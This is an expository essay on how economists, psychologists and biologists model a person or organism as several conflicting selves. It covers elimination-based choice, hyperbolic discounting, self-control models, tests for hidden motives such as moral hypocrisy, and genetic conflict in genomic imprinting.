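Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are. Researchers can count the people in a committee or a married couple, but for a single person the number has to come from something other than the choices the theory is meant to explain. Otherwise, an observer who finds that two selves don't fit the person's choices can add a third, and nothing the person does will prove the observer wrong.

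### Eliminating options in a fixed order

A theory can allow any number of criteria and still be testable if it limits how they operate. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) studies people who apply their criteria one at a time in a fixed order, discarding the options that fail each one.

In their example, a driver has three routes to work. Route C is the shortest, followed by A and then B. She knows that B has less traffic than C, but not how the traffic on A compares with either. She first rules out any route that she knows is busier than another open route, then takes the shortest of those left. If only A and B are open, she takes A because it is shorter. If only B and C are open, she takes B because it has less traffic. If only A and C are open, she takes C because it is shorter. These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them. When all three routes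 are open, B eliminates C, and she takes A because it is shorter than B.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that someone's choices fit a procedure with two such steps exactly when they pass two tests:

- An option that the person chooses from each of two menus is also the choice when the menus are combined.
- If she chooses steak over fish when there is nothing else, and also when there is a long list of pizzas, she doesn't choose fish when there are only a few of those pizzas.

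However many criteria there are, an option that beats every other option in pairwise choices must also win when all the options are available together. The first criterion that separates it from each rival must favour it, so no criterion can eliminate it.

The restaurant customer breaks this rule. He prefers fish to steak and fish to frog's legs when offered only two dishes, yet he orders steak when offered all three. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, point out that no sequence of eliminations can produce this. (It could if he preferred frog's legs to fish, because his choices would then form a cycle.) The theory is therefore testable, because it rules out some choices, but it fails to cover some sensible behaviour, since the customer is only drawing a conclusion from the menu.

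People and animals do sometimes choose in cycles of the kind that elimination can explain. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment with three options in which 64 per cent of people chose in a cycle at least once. They also describe Thomas Waite's 2001 study, in which grey jays could fetch raisins from the far end of a tube. All the birds preferred one raisin at 28 centimetres to two at 42, and two at 42 to three at 56. But none preferred one raisin at 28 centimetres to three at 56, and a quarter chose in a consistent cycle.

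A bird might do this if it ignored small differences. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed this idea in 1969, and *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) develops it. Suppose a jay first compares the number of raisins, ignoring a difference of one, and then chooses the shorter tube if the raisins haven't settled the matter. It will choose one raisin over two and two over three because the tubes are shorter, but three over one because a difference of two counts. If it could choose among all three tubes, three raisins would eliminate one, and the bird would take two raisins at 42 centimetres. An experimenter could test this prediction, but even if it proved right, we wouldn't have to credit the jay with two goals, since comparing raisins and then distance may be a quick way to pursue the single goal of getting food efficiently.

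In other models, the steps do represent a conflict. *Self Control and Behavioral Choices* (Borah and Garg, 2021) describes a person who first discards the options she would feel most guilty about, then chooses what she most wants from the rest. The paper attributes the first step to a "should-self" and the second to a "want-self". Because there are only two selves and they act in a fixed order, Borah and Garg can work out which choice patterns the model implies and how much of each self's ranking an observer can recover.

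### Conflict over time

The woman's choices depend on when she makes them as well as on what is on the menu. Psychologists and economists study this by asking people to choose between a small reward that comes soon and a larger one that comes later. One common formula for what a reward is worth in advance is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is its value on arrival, D is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, 50 euros now is worth 50, while 100 euros in ten days is worth 100/11, or about 9.1. The smaller sum wins easily. If we add thirty days to both delays, the smaller sum is worth 50/31, about 1.6, and the larger one is worth 100/41, about 2.4. Now the larger sum wins. As the days go by, the person will change her mind when the smaller sum is nine days away, a change that economists call a preference reversal.

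The formula describes a hyperbola. Standard economic theory instead uses exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Adding thirty days to both delays then reduces the value of both rewards by the same factor, so their ranking never changes.

The same calculation fits the woman's lunches if we measure time in hours. Suppose the pleasure of cake is worth 50, the benefit of going without is worth 100 but comes ten hours later, and k is 1 per hour. When the slice is in front of her, the cake is worth 50 and going without is worth 9.1, so the cake wins. A day ahead, the cake is worth 2 and going without about 2.9, so she leaves cake out of the order. The formula also predicts that she should order the cake if she had to order at eight in the morning for lunch at one, because it would be worth 8.3 and going without 6.3, though nobody has seen her do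 this.

*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews experiments in which hyperbolic curves fit people's choices better than exponential ones. Pigeons also switch from the larger reward to the smaller one as both come closer, so the effect isn't just due to human culture or hints from the experimenter.

### One self after another, or one self bargaining

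The economist Robert Strotz argued in the 1950s that anyone who discounts the future non-exponentially will make plans and later want to abandon them. On his account, a woman ordering lunch and the same woman eating it later are in effect two agents with different preferences, and the earlier one has to plan around the later one.

David Laibson gave this idea a simpler formula in the 1990s. Rewards lose value exponentially with delay, and any reward that isn't immediate is also multiplied by a number β below 1. If β is 0.4 and we ignore the exponential discounting, 100 later is worth only 40, so 50 now is better. When both rewards are in the future, the 50 is worth 20 and the 100 is worth 40, so the 100 is better. Under this formula, conflict therefore arises only when one of the rewards is immediate. Ainslie objects that preferences also reverse when neither reward is immediate. People who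 chose $50 in one year over $100 in three years often switched to the $100 when both payments were delayed by another three years.

Ainslie himself thinks that a single process of valuing rewards can account for both temptation and self-control, without a separate faculty of will or brain centres with incompatible goals. He sees the conflict as one between the person's states of motivation at different times, and compares these states to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by giving in now while the others hold out, but if they all give in, they all do worse than if they had all held out.

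What makes cooperation possible, in his view, is that people treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do tomorrow. Suppose a woman faces the same temptation every day, worth 60 at once, and would get 100 a day later by resisting. With k at 1 per day, giving in today is worth 60 and resisting is worth 50. If she believes that whatever she does today she will also do on the next three days, she has to compare two series:

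- Giving in: 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125.
- Resisting: 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3.

She now prefers to resist, although today's rewards have not changed. If her discount curve were exponential, adding up the days would never reverse her choice.

This explains how someone can resist a slice of cake while looking straight at it, which is hard to explain if the later self simply takes over. But Ainslie admits that the woman's choice then depends on what she expects of herself, so an observer who knows all the rewards and delays still can't be sure what she will choose. He also says that the effect of choosing for a whole series at once is the least studied of his predictions.

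A reversal may not involve a change in preferences. Manzini and Mariotti describe a person who discounts exponentially but, when two rewards differ little in present value, ignores the difference and takes the larger reward. Suppose each day of delay removes 10 per cent of a reward's value and she ignores differences below 5. She then prefers 50 now to 100 in ten days, which is worth about 35 to her now. Thirty days earlier, the same two rewards are worth 2.1 and 1.5, so she ignores the difference and picks the 100.

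### Reversals without inconsistency

A simpler reason for changing one's mind is learning something new. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, discuss an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week in advance, but only about 20 per cent did when they could choose again on the day. Many economists have taken this as a classic case of inconsistent preferences.

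Strack and Taubinsky show that people with perfectly consistent preferences could produce the same figures. Suppose that on any given day a person has an 80 per cent chance of liking the unhealthy snack 1 unit more than the healthy one, and a 20 per cent chance of feeling so full of rich food that she likes it 5 units less. If she doesn't know in advance how she will feel, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 compared with the healthy one, so she plans to eat the healthy one. On the day, she will usually change her mind. If 38 per cent of people are in her position and the rest already know how they will feel, about 50 per cent choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent choose it on the day, and everyone who switches does so from healthy to unhealthy.

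This could also be true of the woman with the cake. If she enjoys the slice four days out of five but feels awful after it on the fifth, she might sensibly choose not to order it and still eat it most times someone puts it in front of her.

Only an extreme pattern of choices can rule out this kind of explanation. Strack and Taubinsky consider options that lie along a line, such as amounts of work to do today, where people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If an observer knows a person's full ranking in advance, that person's later choices contradict consistent preferences only if she reverses some pair of options *every* time. They know of no experiment of this type that has found such a pattern. The woman doesn't show it either, since she usually eats the cake, but not always.

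Attempts to measure inconsistency have the same problem. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to divide a task equally between two days but on average does 45 per cent of it on the first day. If the burden of effort rises with its square, estimates of β from these data range from 0.56 to 1.53, depending on what she learns about her workload and when. At 0.56 she gives too much weight to the present, and at 1.53 she gives too much to the future. They think researchers can do better if the choices involve something whose value to the person doesn't change in the meantime, such as money in the distant future.

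### Paying to have fewer options

Commitment helps to distinguish learning from conflict. Someone who expects only to learn how she feels has no reason to give up an option. In the snack example, being free to decide on the day is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 more than a guarantee of the healthy snack, because she can take the unhealthy one when she wants it and avoid it when she doesn't. But if she expects to choose something she now thinks is bad for her, it makes sense to sacrifice something to remove that option.

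People and animals do this. Ainslie cites experiments in which pigeons peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Shoppers buy tempting foods in small packets although large ones are much cheaper per unit, and students volunteer for early deadlines. The woman's empty cupboard is weaker evidence because she loses nothing by leaving cake in the shop.

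Someone who doesn't pay for commitment may still be in conflict, since people pay to prevent a lapse only if they foresee it. According to Strack and Taubinsky, studies typically find that people are only partly aware of their own inconsistency. They also report that adding data on commitment contracts to one such experiment did little to narrow the range of time preferences that would fit the data.

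A desire for commitment doesn't show what kind of conflict there is either. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, compare two explanations. In the changing-selves model, which develops Strotz's idea, the person avoids temptation because she may give in to it, and its strength varies by chance. In the costly-self-control model, due to Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, she also avoids temptation because resisting it is unpleasant. Like the dual-self model, this explanation needs only one objective, provided that the objective applies to a food together with the menu it came from.

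Let u be how good an option is by her considered judgement and v how tempting it is. For the woman, going without cake has u = 10 and v = 0, while cake has u = 0 and v = 8. With costly self-control, a menu is worth

max(u + v) − max(v),

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. A lunch with no cake is worth 10. If she can choose whether to have cake, the lunch is worth 10 − 8 = 2. She leaves the cake, but resisting it costs her 8.

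In the changing-selves model, she picks the option with the highest v + Au, where A is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn on the day. Cake scores 8 and going without scores 10A, so she resists only when A is above 0.8. If all values of A are equally likely, this happens 20 per cent of the time, and the lunch is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2.

| | Changing selves | Costly self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a lunch without cake | 10 | 10 |
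| Value of a lunch with optional cake | 2 | 2 |
| How often she eats the cake | 80 per cent | Never |

She is equally keen to keep cake off the menu in both models, so an observer who knows only which lunches she orders can't tell the models apart. Dekel and Lipman prove that for every costly-self-control model, some changing-selves model predicts all the same choices of menus.

The difference between the two models appears when the observer also sees what the woman takes from the menu. Dekel and Lipman show that if both models predict the same behaviour at the table, and agree on how good each option is on its own, the one with costly self-control implies a stronger desire for commitment. They also show that a person's choices of menus fit at most one changing-selves model. The observer can therefore use the woman's choices of menus to calculate how often she should eat the cake under that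 model, and compare this with how often she does.

He could find the value of the optional-cake lunch by offering her a lottery between a lunch with no cake and a lunch where she has to eat it. If she thinks the optional-cake lunch is as good as a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of no cake, its value is 2 out of 10, and the changing-selves model predicts that she will eat the cake 80 per cent of the time. If she eats it only 30 per cent of the time, giving in accounts for 3 of the 8 points lost, and resisting must account for the other 5. This calculation assumes that she knows how tempted she will be. If she eats the cake 90 per cent of the time, neither model fits, and the most likely explanation is that she has overestimated her willpower.

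## Testing the claim that a hidden motive is at work

The woman who leaves cake out of her lunches but usually eats it when it arrives may have overestimated her willpower, or she may want something she doesn't admit to wanting. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, often gave explanations of the second kind. One of his patients stumbled on a branch on a park path and threw it into a hedge so that it wouldn't hurt anyone. On his way home he worried that it was sticking out of the hedge, so he went back and put it where he had found it. Freud remarked that anyone else could see the branch was more dangerous on the path. He concluded that putting it back was a hostile act, which the patient explained to himself as an attempt to protect people, his original motive for moving the branch.

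### Three accounts of hidden motives

On Freud's account, a wish that someone can't acknowledge still influences what he does and comes out in disguise, for example in a dream, a slip of the tongue or a forgotten appointment. Freud did not think one wish lay behind everything a person did. His patient had both a kind impulse and a hostile one, and the hidden motive explains only the second trip.

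The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may give himself away by seeming nervous, while someone who believes what he says has no lie to be nervous about. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that deceiving people takes less mental effort if you believe the falsehood yourself, and that others may punish the deception less if they discover it. People who overestimate themselves also seem more confident, which brings social advantages. But natural selection could have favoured self-deception for these effects, as it favoured a taste for sugar, without giving anyone a motive to deceive or to gain these advantages.

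In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue more broadly that people compete for status and allies much of the time while sincerely believing that they have nobler aims, and that this shapes schools, charities and hospitals. For example, families may pay for medical care partly to show that they care about the patient. This would explain why people spend so much on treatment and take so little interest in how well a hospital performs.

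### Conflict without a hidden goal

Davidson's *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, first published in 1982 and reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), uses Freud's example of the branch to make a different point. Suppose the man on the tram decides that, all things considered, going back is not worth the time and trouble, and then goes back anyway. He has a reason for going, since he wants to remove a danger. The puzzle is why he didn't act on his own conclusion.

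Davidson answers that the wish to move the branch affects the man twice. At first it is one consideration among others, and he judges that the others outweigh it. Then it makes him ignore his principle that he should do whatever he thinks best overall. But wanting to move a branch is no argument against that principle, so the wish causes him to ignore it without giving him a reason to.

It is ordinary for one person's wish to cause another person's desire without being a reason for it. A man may grow a beautiful flower because he wants his neighbour to come into his garden. His wish causes her to want a closer look, but it isn't her reason for coming. Davidson concludes that a single mind must also contain partly independent structures of beliefs and desires, each more consistent than the whole mind. These structures can overlap and needn't be small agents, and the person may be fully aware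 of everything in them.

If Freud is right that the patient was hostile, going back was a sensible way to get what he wanted, and there is no irrationality left to explain. Davidson warns that when we explain irrationality too well, "we turn it into a concealed form of rationality". He also warns that an observer who finds too much incoherence in someone loses the background of consistent beliefs needed to call anything irrational.

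Not everyone accepts that irrationality requires a divided mind. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, defends Davidson against the philosopher John Heil, who finds the idea of a divided mind implausible once the metaphor is spelled out and thinks other models can explain irrationality without it. Mele (1998) offers one such model in *Real Self-Deception*, arguing that it is a mistake to model self-deception on one person deceiving another. That comparison leads to the two paradoxes described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*. As deceiver, a person would have to disbelieve what she believes as the deceived, and her plan to deceive herself should fail because she knows about it. Von Hippel and Trivers try to avoid these paradoxes by separating conscious from unconscious memories and attitudes. On Mele's view, this separation is unnecessary because a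 wish can bias how someone gathers and weighs evidence without any plan to deceive. For example, a mother who hopes her son isn't stealing from her may remember best the days when no money was missing.

The psychologist Robert Kurzban goes furthest in denying that the mind is unified. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), he describes it as a collection of specialised modules that evolved for different jobs and share only some of their information. People can therefore hold contradictory beliefs without any motive for doing so, just as they can still see one line as longer than another after measuring both and finding them equal. Kurzban compares the module that explains a person's behaviour to others with a government's press secretary, who may do the job better by not knowing certain facts. So he agrees with Trivers about why people believe flattering things about themselves,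 but he doesn't think the modules all serve a single objective that the person has.

The behaviour may also come from neither a hidden motive nor a conflict. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander makes fun of both explanations by having people offer them to a robot that only shoots at blue pixels.

### The substitution test

Someone who wants an outcome can usually get it in more than one way. If a hidden motive is at work, blocking one of these ways should make the others more common, and supplying an excuse that makes one of them respectable should shift behaviour towards it. If the behaviour comes instead from processes that don't coordinate, blocking one kind of behaviour should change only that kind.

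Suppose the woman eats cake four days a week, and every slice comes from the same colleague, who then goes on leave for a month. If she secretly wants cake, we would expect her to join a table where other people are sharing some, or to mention that her birthday is coming up. If she responds to cake only when she sees it, she will eat less until the colleague returns.

We can test the claim about Freud's patient in the same way. Suppose a gardener takes the branch away before the patient gets back. If the patient wants to hurt someone, he may leave something else on the path. If he has a compulsion to undo whatever he has just done, he won't look for a substitute, but on another day he may get off the tram to put back a harmless leaf he had moved.

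The observer has to name the outcome and the likely substitutes before testing the claim. A person may regularly end up with an outcome without having a hidden motive for it, because conflicting processes can produce a compromise that none of them favours.

The test is also weaker when it relies on an excuse than when it relies on blocking. An excuse may weaken one of two conflicting processes and let the other win, so we would expect a shift from an open conflict as well as from a hidden objective. A person who looks for an excuse, or arranges one in advance, gives better evidence of a hidden objective, because a process that only reacts to what is in front of it would not do this.

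### A film as an excuse

In 1979, the psychologists Melvin Snyder, Robert Kleck and colleagues asked students to choose a seat at one of two screens to watch a film. Someone working for the researchers was already sitting at each screen, and one of these two people wore a leg brace. When the screens showed the same film, 58 per cent of the students sat with the person wearing the brace. When they showed different films, only 17 per cent did.

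The researchers varied which film played on which side, so about half of the students should have sat next to the person with the brace if they had cared only about the films. Choosing between two films let the students avoid that person without seeming to. A second experiment gave a similar result, but both experiments were small.

This is good evidence that the students had a reason for their choice that they preferred not to show. It is weaker evidence for a single hidden objective, because a student might feel uneasy near disabled people and also sincerely want to avoid hurting anyone's feelings. When there is only one film, sitting elsewhere looks like a snub, so the wish to avoid hurting anyone keeps the student from acting on the unease. That wish no longer stops them when a second film gives them another apparent reason to sit elsewhere. The students also didn't have to look for an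 excuse, because the researchers provided one.

Later studies of avoidance don't test the effect of an excuse, but they suggest different causes for the avoidance. *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes* (2003) reports that people react to disability with pity and a desire to help as well as with disgust and anxiety, and suggests that the negative reactions may come partly from a mechanism that evolved to protect people from infection. If so, the avoidance may be closer to a reflex than to a goal. But in *Social comfort and attractiveness perception*, Pazhoohi et al. found that people who worried more about germs were no less comfortable with the idea of meeting a disabled person, and they suggest that social stigma may be a better explanation.

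### A coin that nearly always favours its owner

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied people who want to appear fair. *In a very different voice* (1997) describes three studies with 80 women students. Each woman had to take one of two tasks and leave the other for a second participant, not knowing that this participant was fictitious. One task came with a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. In the first study, 16 of the 20 women took the better task for themselves, and only one of the 20 said afterwards that doing so was moral.

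In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to decide. Ten of the 20 women flipped it, and nine of these ten took the better task. If they had all obeyed a fair coin, a result at least this favourable would happen about once in a hundred experiments. About five of them would normally have lost the toss, so most of the losers probably ignored the result or found a way to read it in their own favour. Nobody can tell which of the nine did so. Of the ten women who didn't flip the coin, nine also took the better task. Flipping the coin changed how the women reached the outcome while the outcome stayed the same, which is the pattern the substitution test is meant to detect.

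In the third study, the women could let the experimenter assign the tasks. They were significantly more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the better task. Batson and his colleagues concluded that many people want to appear moral while still benefiting from not being moral, a motive they call moral hypocrisy.

Conflicting sub-processes could also produce these results. A woman might flip the coin because she honestly intends to obey it, then lose the toss and give in to temptation. This resembles the changing-selves model, in which the person who plans is not quite the person who acts. If this explanation is right, she should be just as willing to use a coin whose result she can't fudge.

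*Moral hypocrisy* (2014) reports three studies with 256 participants in total. In one experiment, participants played a dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money with another. They were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. This is hard to explain if they meant to be fair when they chose the coin and gave in to temptation later. It suggests that they chose the coin because it let them seem fair and keep the money, and it is the best evidence here that one objective guided both the choice of the coin and the fudging.

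The researchers also take this as evidence that hypocrites don't deceive themselves. In their first two studies, people who valued conformity more tended to be more hypocritical, which suggests that hypocrites want to look good to others. If so, they hide this goal from others but know they have it. Not everyone had this goal, since people who cared more about everyone's welfare tended to do what they said was right.

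Batson disagrees about self-deception. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered whether people might appear moral to themselves by misperceiving what they had done or by avoiding comparing it with their standards. They found support for the second. In one study, they placed a mirror in front of some participants, and those who flipped the coin then took the better task only about half the time. The mirror didn't let anyone else see what they were doing, so they must have cared how they appeared to themselves. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concludes from the whole series of studies that moral hypocrisy can fully succeed only with self-deception. Both sides could be right about some of the people they tested, since a group's average doesn't show that each member has the same motive.

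Two other explanations did not hold up well. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the idea that people fudged the coin toss because social standards weren't on their minds. People who take the better task after a toss also tend to rate their decision as more moral, and the researchers found no sign that this was only because some of them had won honestly. The basic result doesn't depend on a coin toss. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* describes a study in which 42 people could let a computer assign a short task and a tedious one at random. Eighty-five per cent instead gave themselves the short task and thought this was fair.

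### Why asking people does not settle it

The simplest way to learn someone's motive is to ask, but people sometimes lie. Moskowitz (2024) notes that they hide attitudes that others would disapprove of, even from pollsters and on questionnaires. In the first two studies by Pazhoohi et al., participants reported about the same comfort with disabled and non-disabled people. In the other two, participants chose to stand further away from disabled figures, some of them in virtual reality. These results show that questions and behaviour can lead to different conclusions, but they don't prove that anybody gave a false answer, since the two measures come from separate studies.

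People may also give a sincere answer that is wrong. The most famous evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, known as P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up an explanation without realising it.

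The case shows that someone can give a fluent reason for an action without access to its cause. But P.S. was one man with an unusual brain, and he may have been offering a reasonable guess because someone had asked him a question. Researchers also disagree about how far the operation divides a person. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two split-brain patients could report, in words or with either hand, whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view, contrary to what the usual account predicts.

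Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in people with ordinary brains. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Three times per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers included suspicions that came up later. People who didn't notice often justified their choice by citing features of the rejected face, such as earrings that the woman they had picked wasn't wearing. The researchers called this choice blindness.

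Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, so the result may not extend to choices they care about. People may also be able to explain their choices better than the original experiment suggests. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated it, but had a trained interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had made a choice. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. Neither experiment shows that people have hidden motives, because a person can be wrong about why she chose a face without having a motive for getting it wrong.

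Researchers have also tried to avoid relying on self-report by measuring bodily reactions. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes the first published attempt to demonstrate self-deception by experiment, which Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim made in 1979. They wanted to show that a person could hold two contradictory beliefs at once, be unaware of doing so and have a motive for it. Participants listened to thirty clips and said which were of their own voice. People's bodies tend to react more strongly to their own voice, and the participants' bodies did so even when they said the voice was someone else's. Participants who had just been told that they had done badly in a test were more likely to mistake their own voice for another person's, which fits a motive to avoid thinking about oneself. One objection is that a bodily reaction isn't a belief, since the skin may respond to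 a familiar sound without any part of the mind concluding that the voice is the person's own.

If the woman denies that she wants cake, her denial is some evidence against a hidden objective, not evidence for one, though it doesn't rule one out. Davidson points out that speech gives no more direct access to someone's motives than other behaviour does, because an observer has to interpret it too.

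### When the motive explains every outcome

Freud believed that every dream fulfils a wish. One of his patients had gone to some trouble to avoid spending the summer near her mother-in-law, and then dreamed that she was going on holiday with her. This looked like a clear exception, but Freud replied that she wanted him to be wrong and that the dream had fulfilled that wish. If this reply is always available, no dream can count against the theory.

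Claims about status have the same weakness. If a man gives money to charity openly, we can say he wants people to admire his generosity. If he gives anonymously, we can say he wants the few who find out to admire his modesty, and if he gives nothing, that he wants to seem tough-minded. A theory that fits all three outcomes equally well gains no support from any of them, because a result can support a theory only if a different result would have counted against it. Suppose the probability that people will move away from someone when they have an excuse is 0.8 under one theory and 0.5 under its rival. If they move away, the odds in favour of the first theory rise by a factor of 1.6, and if they stay, the odds fall to 0.4 of what they were.

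Defenders of hidden motives can reply that the problem is careless use of the idea. In *Self-Deception*, Gregg and Mahadevan (2014) accept that everyday examples of self-deception depend on interpretation and may be as mistaken as far-fetched psychoanalytic diagnoses, so they want experiments. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that many of Freud's claims are testable. He objected that Freud's evidence came from patients whose answers Freud may have influenced.

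Trivers's theory can also make risky predictions. If people deceive themselves to avoid detection, they should do it more when they face listeners who are good at spotting lies, and less when nobody is listening. Simler and Hanson can add that one motive may explain many facts that otherwise seem unrelated, just as a single goal can replace a long list of rules. This argument is fair as long as they don't adjust the motive to fit each new fact. They also accept that people have the nobler motives, which makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, because any exception may be due to one of those motives.

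*The Effects of Effort on Helping the Physically Disabled* shows how hard it can be to hold a theory to its predictions. The researchers compared how much help people gave to a disabled person, who depended entirely on others for the task, and to a non-disabled person. The amount did not differ when helping took little effort, but the disabled person got significantly more help when it took a lot. If the helpers secretly wanted to avoid disabled people, we would expect the opposite, because the effort gave them an excuse to refuse. The researchers concluded that a sense of social responsibility outweighed both the effort and the tendency to avoid. A defender of hidden motives could reply that the helpers wanted to look good, and that abandoning someone helpless looks especially bad. An experimenter could test this by letting people refuse without anyone ever finding out. If they still help,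 the defender should give up that explanation rather than change it to say that they wanted to impress themselves.

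## Treating organisms as agents when their genes conflict

Evolutionary biologists often ascribe goals to animals without meaning that the animals have those motives. For example, a biologist may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Nobody thinks a bee has this motive, even unconsciously. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. The biologist's statement is shorthand for saying that the behaviour evolved because it helped to pass on the genes behind it.

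Treating an organism as an agent means describing fitness as its overall goal and finding food or a mate as a means to it. An animal that only executes adaptations can still be described as if it were maximising fitness. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends this practice because it produces predictions. A biologist who asks what an animal "should" do to leave the most descendants gets a definite answer to compare with what animals do. Gardner adds that people solve problems about agents with goals much better than the same problems in abstract form.

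### The organism or natural selection

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha separates two ways of talking about agents in evolution. According to Wilson's review of the book, one treats the evolved organism as the agent, while the other treats natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second tends to mislead, because selection does not reliably maximise anything except under restrictive assumptions.

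Even the first way requires that the animal's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose, and argues that biologists assume it when they move from the functions of traits to the goals of an organism. Only a whole organism can have a goal, though its traits can have functions. For example, a meerkat's alarm call has the function of warning others, but the meerkat itself sees the danger and wants to warn them.

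He takes the idea from human agency, where it requires that a person's goals be mostly consistent with one another and that her actions tend to further them. Small lapses don't matter, but if there are too many, we can no longer say what she is trying to do.

An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Foraging helps the ant survive, while climbing helps the fluke, so a biologist who looked for one goal behind both behaviours would misunderstand the ant.

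Okasha illustrates the second part with an imaginary gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't inherit it. Such a gene could spread, for instance if the surviving pups got more milk. We could explain why this behaviour evolved, but we couldn't explain it by what the mouse was trying to achieve, because the killing leaves her with fewer surviving young.

Genes in the same body usually have the same interests, in that whatever helps one to spread helps the others. This is because meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each gene a 50 per cent chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. With those odds, a gene can leave more copies only by helping the organism to reproduce. *Social Justice, Genetic Justice, and the Veil of Ignorance* compares this to an argument by Harsanyi, the economist who proved the theorem about weighted sums. He argued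 that someone who judges a society without knowing which place in it will be hers has reason to consider everyone's welfare equally.

In *Genetic conflict within the individual*, Trivers names two main sources of conflict: genes in one organism may differ in how they are related to its relatives, and some genes get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm.

### A foetus and its half-siblings

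Suppose a foetus can take extra food from its mother, who would otherwise have used it for later children by other fathers. The food raises the foetus's expected number of offspring by B and lowers that of its half-siblings by C in total. A gene that causes the foetus to take the food gains B, but loses C multiplied by the chance r that a half-sibling has inherited the same copy. It therefore spreads if

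B − rC > 0.

If the gene came from the mother, r is 1/2, because she passes on each of her genes to half of her children. If it came from the father, r is zero, provided the fathers are unrelated. If the gene has the same effect whichever parent it came from, r is the average of the two, 1/4. The table shows what happens when B is 1.5 and C is 4.

| Gene in the foetus | r | Taking the food pays if | Net gain |
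|---|---|---|---|
| From the mother | 1/2 | B > C/2 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |
| From the father | 0 | B > 0 | 1.5 |
| Origin makes no difference | 1/4 | B > C/4 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |

So a gene will spread if it makes the foetus take less food when the gene comes from the mother, or more when it comes from the father. If B were above 2, taking the food would benefit all three. The conflict would also disappear if the later children had the same father as the foetus, because r would then be 1/2 in every row.

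We could treat the foetus as one agent by giving its maternal and paternal genes equal weight. The average of B − C/2 and B is B − C/4, which is also the condition for a gene whose origin makes no difference. This average describes how the foetus would behave if it followed that compromise, but its actual behaviour depends on how the genes act.

Genes can act according to which parent they came from because of genomic imprinting, in which chemical marks from the egg or sperm determine whether the foetus uses its mother's or its father's copy of a gene. Suppose both copies of a gene can produce a growth factor, a protein that makes the foetus grow. The paternal copy spreads best when the total is 10 units, and the maternal copy when it is 6. At any total between the two, selection favours paternal copies that produce more and maternal copies that produce less, until the maternal copy produces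 nothing and the paternal copy produces all 10. With a protein that restrains growth, the paternal copy is the one that ends up producing nothing. The biologist David Haig, who developed the theory, calls this the "loudest voice prevails" principle.

### A growth factor and its receptor

Two mouse genes fit this prediction closely. One of them, Igf2, codes for insulin-like growth factor 2, which makes the foetus grow. In 1991 Thomas DeChiara, Elizabeth Robertson and Argiris Efstratiadis reported that mice with a broken copy from their father grew to about 60 per cent of normal weight, while mice with a broken copy from their mother were normal in size, because the maternal copy is silent in most tissues.

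Igf2r codes for a receptor that removes the growth factor and sends it to be broken down. In the same year, Denise Barlow and colleagues found that mice use the copy of this gene from their mother. Mice that inherit a broken copy from her are roughly 30 per cent heavier at birth and usually die around then. They tend to survive if they also lack the growth factor, so an excess of it seems to cause the deaths.

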